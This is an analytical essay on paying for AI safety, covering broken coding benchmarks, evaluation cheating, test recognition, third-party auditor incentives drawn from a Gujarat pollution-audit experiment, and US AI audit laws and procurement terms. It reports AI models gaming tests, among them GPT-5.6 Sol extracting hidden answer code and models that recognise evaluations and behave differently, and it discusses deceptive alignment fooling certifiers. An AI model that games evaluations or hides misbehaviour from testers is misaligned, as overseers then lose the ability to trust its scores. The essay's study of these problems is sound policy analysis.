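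According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied existing solutions. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, relays a study by the coding company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with access to existing answers and 73.0% without it. On these figures, the model was still quite capable without copying, which added about 14 points to its score.

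### Counting rules that change the result

Testers also have to decide how to treat an attempt that reaches the right answer by forbidden means. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

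METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
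|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The differences are so large because few tasks are long enough to test a model this capable. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 70 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves out the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The estimated horizon is therefore below, equal to or above 70 hours, respectively.

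METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants honest work. For someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, this may understate what it can do, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

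The choice also affects how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would appear far ahead of both. If a customer had promised a bonus for a horizon above 24 hours, the developer would have earned it under either alternative but not under METR's usual rule. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the two sides would also have to agree on the wording before the test.

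### Safety scores that rise with capability

A buyer who wants safety can pay for higher scores on a safety benchmark, but a developer may be able to raise the score just by making the model more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this was likely to happen. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

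The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. Among 26 chat models tested on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The researchers calculated the capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and zero means there is no consistent relation.

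Researchers used MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. Their scores had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1% respectively, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The alignment scores also had correlations of 79.8% and 61.5% with the computing power used in training.

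These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they are imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value between about 30% and 80%. That range assumes the models are independent, but several came from the same families. A correlation with capability is also unsurprising for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, because they test people's preferences and people usually prefer answers from more capable models. The result is weaker evidence about tests of narrower safety properties.

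A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But a buyer who pays for the whole score pays for an improvement that the developer would probably have made anyway to sell a better model. The government made the same mistake when it paid a placement firm for the job that Anna would have found by herself.

The buyer could instead predict a model's score from its capability and pay only for the excess over that prediction. Suppose models typically score 50 on a safety test plus 5 for each unit of capability. A model with a capability of 4 that scores 72 is 2 points above its predicted score, while one with a capability of 1 that scores 61 is 6 points above. The second developer has done more for safety relative to its model's capability, even though its model scored lower. The buyer may still need the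 first model if it cares about the total number of dangerous errors. The excess is also noisier than the score, because errors in the capability estimate affect it too.

Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety tests report how closely scores correlate with capability, but they warn that a low correlation does not prove that a test is good, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. Some safety properties may also get worse as capability rises. In Shen's experiment with the outside service, training made the model more productive but also more likely to break the rules, so a capability test would have given exactly the wrong impression of its compliance.

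### Products that recognise a test

All of these scores are less useful if the product behaves differently during a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, so more accurate instruments would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads.

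This ability to detect a test and behave differently is called test recognition. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote it into their software, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

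A model that recognises a test can behave differently because of it, though it does not necessarily do so. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence of this effect. It reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, and that in some cases it misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. In 2026 METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation, but METR did not quantify this.

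A safety score can be badly distorted even if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of violations is 2%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although customers see as many violations as before. A buyer who paid for the lower rate would reward the developer for a model that was better at recognising tests.

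METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. OpenAI had detected incidents by monitoring how its staff used the model and had reported them to METR, so it would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a low injury count at a refinery can mean either fewer injuries or fewer reports. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on whether its written reasoning looks acceptable, because such training could teach it to conceal its intentions.

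Examining what a model does in real use is the closest equivalent to the Volkswagen road test. Inspectors can compare the rate of violations in use with the rate in tests. A large difference would suggest that the test is unrepresentative or that the model detects that it is being tested. Inspectors need access to the developer's records to make this comparison. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot settle the question.

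### What better tests can fix

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably ask what a buyer should use instead. Without a common test, customers would have to rely on demonstrations and on developers' descriptions of their own products. Testers have also developed remedies for many of the failures:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | Answers that models saw in training | Faulty scoring |
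| Fresh problems or votes | Leaked answers and lucky scores | Tuning to the judges' tastes |
| Independent runs | Misreported scores and favourable settings | Defects in the test itself |
| Agreement across many tests | Defects peculiar to one test | Defects that the tests share |

OpenAI favours private problems. For its GDPVal benchmark, experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers, rather than a program, grade whole answers. This avoids arbitrary requirements, such as a function name the task never mentions, but it costs much more. The problems also stop being private once someone uses them, because a developer that runs its model on its own computers receives every question a tester sends. The tester then has to retire old questions or trust the developer not to train on them.

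Fresh problems are a simple way to check for leaks. If a model scores 80% on old problems and 60% on new ones of the same difficulty, it probably remembers some of the old answers. But SWE-bench Pro shows how easily new problems can bring new defects. OpenAI recommends that experienced programmers write problems specifically for testing instead of adapting old discussions from software projects. It also notes that AI models now make it much cheaper to inspect a benchmark for errors.

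Independent test runs matter because developers choose the settings for their own tests, although it also matters who pays the independent tester. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety says it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 on that benchmark. This was good evidence that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but it could not show that about 30% of the tasks were broken, because both organisations used the same tasks.

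Comparing many tests is the best protection against a defect in one of them. When METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. Ren and colleagues' finding that capability benchmarks largely agree supports this approach. A model that leads on a dozen of them is probably more capable, whereas a lead on one may only show that the model is well suited to that test. The approach works less well for safety. If several safety tests track capability, their average is mostly another capability score, and if a model recognises all of them as tests, their agreement is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

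## Who pays the tester

An AI developer that hires its own tester can hire a different one next year, so a tester that reports a bad result may lose the client. Accountants, credit rating agencies and the firms that verify carbon credits have the same problem, since the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which someone else chose and paid the auditors. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

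### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules were strict. Team members needed relevant degrees, teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

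The plants hired and paid the auditors, and competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required samples. The Board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

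The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233, which had to accept the assignment. They paid these auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, regardless of what they reported. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. If the checks were independent, an auditor that made up its readings on ten visits had about an 11% chance of escaping every check.

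In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy, which they measured by comparing the auditors' readings with the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles such as soot and dust, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of the plants in that range and 59% over the limit. If the plants had been controlling their emissions just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit. The researchers concluded that the auditors had invented figures.

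These are the approximate results for all pollutants, based on the researchers' regressions:

| Readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some auditors kept misreporting. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

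Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the unreformed one. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The difference was larger for water pollution (0.30), but small and statistically insignificant for air pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the Board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

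The pollution estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping readings at the 99th percentile lowers it from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Accurate audits could change the plants' behaviour because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants.

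### What each change contributed

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would not work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even if somebody checked a few readings. Without any checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe from the plant. An auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would have reason to skip it, whoever had appointed them.

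Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for earlier trends and changes at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, and the number of firms auditing these plants rose from 18 to 27 between the two years, so a change of auditors may explain part of the jump. The bonus also cannot explain the higher readings that auditors were already reporting in the first year.

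The bonus was also too small to make honest work profitable by itself. The researchers estimated that travelling to a plant and sampling it properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, while falling from the top of the pay scale to the bottom cost an auditor only 17,500. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have invented the readings and accepted the lower fee. Those who did the work presumably wanted to keep their certification and their place in the scheme, or preferred to do it properly.

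Repeating the readings allowed the researchers to measure accuracy and pay for it. The colleges took new samples, whereas Gavi's auditors had mostly recounted the clinics' own records. The reform was also cheap, adding about 21,000 rupees ($420) to the cost of each audit, plus the cost of the checks.

Gujarat's plants differ from AI companies in many ways, and the researchers warn against assuming that their results apply to other industries. Few safety properties of an AI system are as easy to measure as the concentration of a pollutant, which two laboratories can measure in the same way.

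### Who audits AI developers

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in early July 2026. It covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and build frontier models, the most advanced AI systems (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and $3 million for later ones.

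*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a related bill, describes the Illinois auditors' powers and duties. They can see any material they reasonably need to check compliance. They must report substantial departures from the law, describe their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the reports, and developers must publish summaries. The law also protects whistleblowers, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so an employee who reports that an auditor has been misled has some protection. These safeguards are useful, but officials cannot easily tell from a report whether the auditor did the work well.

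Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to use one, and the framework takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

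Under the criteria in SB 813, a verifier may accept reasonable market rates from the developer it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the findings. The agency must write procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation for reasons such as misrepresentation or a conflict of interest. The law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of a verifier's tests, and it does not stop a developer from replacing a verifier whose findings it dislikes.

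| | Who selects and pays the auditor | Outside control over the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The regulator could strike it off, but gave reports only a cursory review |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random assignment, with a fixed fee from a central fund | Colleges repeated 20% of readings, and the regulator could strike it off |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | State officials can obtain the report |
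| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The state can withdraw the verifier's designation |

California's ban on payment that depends on the findings removes the crudest form of influence, but verifiers still hope for future work. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $400,000 a year from each developer and normally keeps a client for ten years, so that a client is worth about $4 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the verifier $1.6 million on average, even though the fee for this year's audit stays the same.

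An earlier version of SB 813 would have made a lenient verifier more valuable to developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing it proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to seek certification, but they also gain less from finding a verifier who will certify anything.

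Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, its auditors will depend heavily on the companies' continued cooperation.

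Embedded evaluators can learn things an occasional visitor would miss, but working closely with a company may make them less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms reported more honestly once their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluators who work at a company for months.

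Anthropic had earlier proposed an arrangement closer to the one in Gujarat. In June 2026 it called for a law requiring developers to use independent evaluators. Government money or a pooled fund would keep the evaluators financially independent of any one developer. They would see the unredacted version of the developer's risk report and could publish their disagreements with it. As the committee describes it, the proposal does not include random assignment or repeat testing.

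### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that governments lack the knowledge to regulate AI directly. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout promoting the idea, proposes that the state set safety goals and license expert bodies to check whether companies meet them. These bodies could update their technical standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. Certified companies would gain an advantage over their rivals. The state would withdraw the licence of any verifier that lost its independence from the industry.

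The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a version of this idea called regulatory markets, in which AI companies must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. The non-profit Fathom has drafted model legislation for licensed verifiers and sponsored SB 813. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five licensed verifiers.

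These two measures appear in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI has republished. It accepts that verifiers may understand the technology better than officials do, but objects that developers would typically select and pay them. (It also counts SB 813 as a failed bill. The protection from lawsuits did fail, but California enacted a narrower version without it.)

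Gujarat's experience supports the objection. Its auditors also needed technical qualifications, could lose their certification, and competed hard for business. But they were competing to please the plants, which mostly wanted a cheap report showing compliance. The threat of losing certification did little to deter auditors while nobody systematically checked the readings.

A verifier of AI systems may have more to fear from a false report, since journalists and courts would examine its work closely after a disaster. But disasters may be rare enough that a lenient verifier could prosper for years before one happens. Each client also matters more because there are few large developers. If three verifiers shared six developers equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its business.

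Competition can improve audits if whoever judges the auditors wants accuracy. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors in effect competed on accuracy, because the most accurate half earned the most. A similar scheme for AI would need enough qualified verifiers to choose from and a way to protect developers' secrets. Californian business groups have called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", so random assignment may not be practical yet. A central fund and repeat tests would need fewer verifiers.

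The essay's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay claims with its own money, so it has more reason to assess the risk accurately than a verifier that earns the same fee whether or not its client causes a disaster. But an insurer has little past data for pricing a rare catastrophe, and it cannot lose more than the policy limit or its own capital.

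### Paying for violations found or for none missed

A government that pays verifiers itself still has to decide what to pay for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, built a model of private regulators in which paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught fails, even though better regulators catch more. They recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company.

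In the model, a regulator first decides whether to spend 1 unit of profit on good tools for examining AI systems. In the main example, a regulator with good tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one without them never does. Companies see the regulator's choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. Skipping precautions makes development 50% faster but risks a disaster, and a company the regulator catches has to slow down.

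With a government payment of 1.2, the regulator's profit is:

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it covers the case where good regulation changes what companies do. Under the bounty, a regulator that invests in good tools deters violations and then has none to find, so it loses its investment. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. At a bounty of 2, a regulator that invests earns 0.2 if companies are always unsafe, but loses 1 once they respond by becoming safe. Under the vigilant scheme, the regulator keeps its payment when companies behave safely.

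In general, the vigilant payment g has to satisfy

g > k / (1 − q²)

where k is the extra cost of good tools and q is the chance that a regulator without them catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because two companies compete in the model, and the regulator has to catch both to keep its payment. With k = 1 and q = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If a poor regulator catches half of the unsafe companies, the payment has to exceed 1.33.

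The first row shows a weakness in the vigilant scheme. If companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a regulator earns more by not investing. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Some regulators became complacent, which allowed unsafe behaviour to return. A much larger payment would keep more regulators alert, but it would slow companies down when the risks were low.

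The model assumes that companies can see how good their regulator is and that the government can force them to submit to one. It also matches companies with regulators and gives regulators no reward for leniency, so it leaves out the conflict of interest that the essay warns about. A payment for vigilance would have to compete with whatever a regulator could earn by pleasing its clients.

Most importantly, the government has to discover the violations that regulators miss. Bova and colleagues accept that it would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. The model assumes that it discovers all of them. If it discovers only a fraction d, a regulator with no tools keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the payment has to exceed 1/d times the cost of good tools to make them worthwhile. A government that discovers one missed violation in five has to pay more than 5 times what the tools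 cost, and one that discovers one in a hundred has to pay more than 100 times.

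## Buying safety properties from AI developers

US federal agencies already write safety terms into their contracts for AI systems. These terms rely on the threat of ending the contract rather than on bonuses. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, issued its main clause, 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and will receive or produce government data.

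### Terms already in force

The clause also covers how the model behaves, although its title mentions only safeguarding data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government can run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time.

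A draft from June 2026 required much more. According to Mondaq (2026), contractors would have had to ensure that the model was truthful and a neutral tool free of ideological dogma. No developer can guarantee that, and no court could easily decide whether one had succeeded. The final clause requires effort instead. A court cannot observe effort directly either, but it can read a developer's training and testing records and compare them with what other developers do. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change because she considered the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

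Most of the other duties concern notices, records and the handling of data. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists many of the deadlines, MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* covers the rules on oversight, and ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) mentions encryption and logging. The terms differ greatly in how much an inspector could measure:

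| Term | What an inspector can check | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt data in transit and keep audit logs | Settings and log files | Whether anyone acts on what the logs contain |
| Give 30 days' notice before replacing the model | The two dates | Whether the new model is as safe as the old one |
| Report a material weakening of safety guardrails or truthfulness within seven days | The date of the report | How much weakening is material |
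| Report a known material violation of the clause within 72 hours | When the contractor learned of it and when it reported it | Violations that nobody looked for |
| Provide a summary of the steps the system records as it works | Whether the summary matches the records | The model's internal reasoning |
| Use reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | Training and testing records | Objectivity, and accuracy on questions nobody has tested |

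A contractor can meet every deadline and still supply an unsafe model. The 72-hour period for reporting a violation begins when the contractor has actual knowledge of it, so a contractor can avoid having to report violations by not looking for them. Many contractors resell a model that another company developed. According to Legal 500, they remain responsible even though they may depend on the developer to tell them about changes and incidents. Contractors can show compliance partly with signed statements from subcontractors, according to a law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of compliance unless somebody is likely to check them.

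Agencies also have to include contract terms on political bias. In July 2025, President Trump ordered them to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget director's memorandum M-26-04, turned the order into contract requirements. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the requirements to them too. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

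Under M-26-04, an agency must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. It may also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 criticisms of one party's policies and 100 of the other's, and the model refuses 30 of the first set and 10 of the second. Anyone can check this indicator by recounting the refusals, but the result depends on which topics the tester chose, and two policies may not deserve equal criticism. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum allows vendors to evaluate themselves.

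Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the requirements he lists are mostly requests for documents, and a vendor can supply all of them while the agency still has to judge whether the model is neutral. Calling a requirement material may also expose the vendor to liability under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government. A contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of a material term can owe three times the government's loss.

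The Defense Department issued templates for its own contracts on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes templates for choosing which documents to request, inviting bids and writing the contract itself. MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond after written notice that an answer seems to break the rules, and that officials should treat compliance as a material requirement. Officials may adapt the wording to each purchase. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warns that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

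The same problem affects the GSA's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. A contractor therefore cannot know in advance what would pass. The trade group ACT (2026) had asked for a defined period for contractors to fix a problem before the government ended the contract.

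Even so, a broad right to suspend use lets an agency act on quality that it can recognise but could not prove in court, much as the homeowner can decline to rehire a careless builder. But contractors have to trust the agency to use the right for that purpose, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gives them some reason for doubt. It calls for national security AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). A developer that insists on a safety restriction could therefore lose business.

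The right to inspect is also of little use to a buyer without enough inspectors. In October 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Officials for three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

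### A prize for each safety milestone

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the European Union reward safety directly by paying AI developers to reach a series of safety milestones. The first developer to reach each milestone would receive a sum announced in advance, and the others could compete for the next.

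A developer keeps most of the profit from a more capable model but bears only a fraction of the losses when a model causes harm, so it spends too little on safety. Unlike a research grant, a prize is paid only if somebody succeeds, and developers can use any method to win it. Investors spent billions on larger models because performance improved predictably with size. If prizes led developers to find an equally predictable way to improve safety, private investors might fund safety too.

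Under the brief's proposal, a winner would also have to perform well on ordinary tasks, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. To set the size of the prize, the EU would ask a random sample of developers how large a reward they would need to compete and how much they would pay for AI chips. It would then offer each developer chips at the price named by others who gave a similar answer about the reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably face too high a price for chips. Rehse and colleagues admit that developers might collude, which seems quite likely when only a few companies can compete.

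Measurement is the weakest part of the proposal. For ordinary performance, the brief recommends public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, which it calls "difficult to game". The following year, Singh and colleagues showed that developers had tested many private variants there and published only the best score. A prize for the first model to pass a safety test would encourage the same tactic. Suppose a milestone allows no more than 50 errors on 1,000 questions, and a developer's model has a true error rate of 6%. The model would pass by luck about one time in ten. If the developer enters ten such variants with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three.

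The EU could limit each developer to one entry and repeat the test with new questions before paying. These steps would remove most of the benefit of luck, but the prize could still reward progress that developers would have made anyway. The brief's main example of a safety measure is factual accuracy, which developers already have commercial reasons to improve.

For harmful content, the brief relies on red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. It argues that a varied group of testers is hard to fool. Red teaming is more convincing than a fixed list of questions because new testers can try new tricks. But a prize pays the developer when its model passes, and attackers may find a way round the model's defences a month later. This risk was smaller in Gavi's advance market commitment for vaccines, because trials had already shown that a product matching the required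 profile protected children.

### Tax credits and preference for certified systems

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, a tax reduction for customers who use certified AI systems, priority in government purchasing for companies that lead on safety, and public honours such as a presidential medal. Arbel's political argument is strong, because American politicians have been reluctant to restrict AI companies and a tax credit imposes no new duty on anyone. A credit can also change how a rich company divides its money. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases, and regulators approved hundreds of treatments in the following decades.

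That law had a clear rule for what qualified. A disease normally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, and a regulator then decides whether the drug works. Nobody has an equally clear rule for safety research. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on making its model follow instructions more reliably. If it reclassifies this as safety research, a 20% credit pays it $40 million for work it was doing anyway.

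Arbel accepts that safety work is hard to distinguish from general improvement, and says that he and a co-author have designed audits to address this. He also argues that developers would be irrational to set up elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capability research. He may be right about elaborate schemes, but a company can relabel existing work as safety work with very little effort.

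The credit for customers would reward certified products instead of research spending. In Arbel's example, a business that spent $1 million on a certified service would save $100,000 through a 10% tax credit. He compares this with American tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products. The comparison is encouraging for safety properties that a laboratory can measure as well as a refrigerator's electricity use.

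Several of the properties that Arbel wants to certify are much harder to measure. One is resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. A certifier could observe only that the model seemed honest during the examination, and a deceptive model would try to seem honest too. If a developer had $10 billion of eligible sales, the credit could save its customers up to $1 billion a year, so a certifier that depended on the developer for its fees would be under great pressure to approve the model.

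Priority in government purchasing has similar strengths and weaknesses, but an agency can at least ask for specific evidence for each purchase. Public honours cost little to award. Arbel argues that companies cannot reliably fake prestige, but the private trials on Chatbot Arena cast doubt on that.

### What a buyer can verify today

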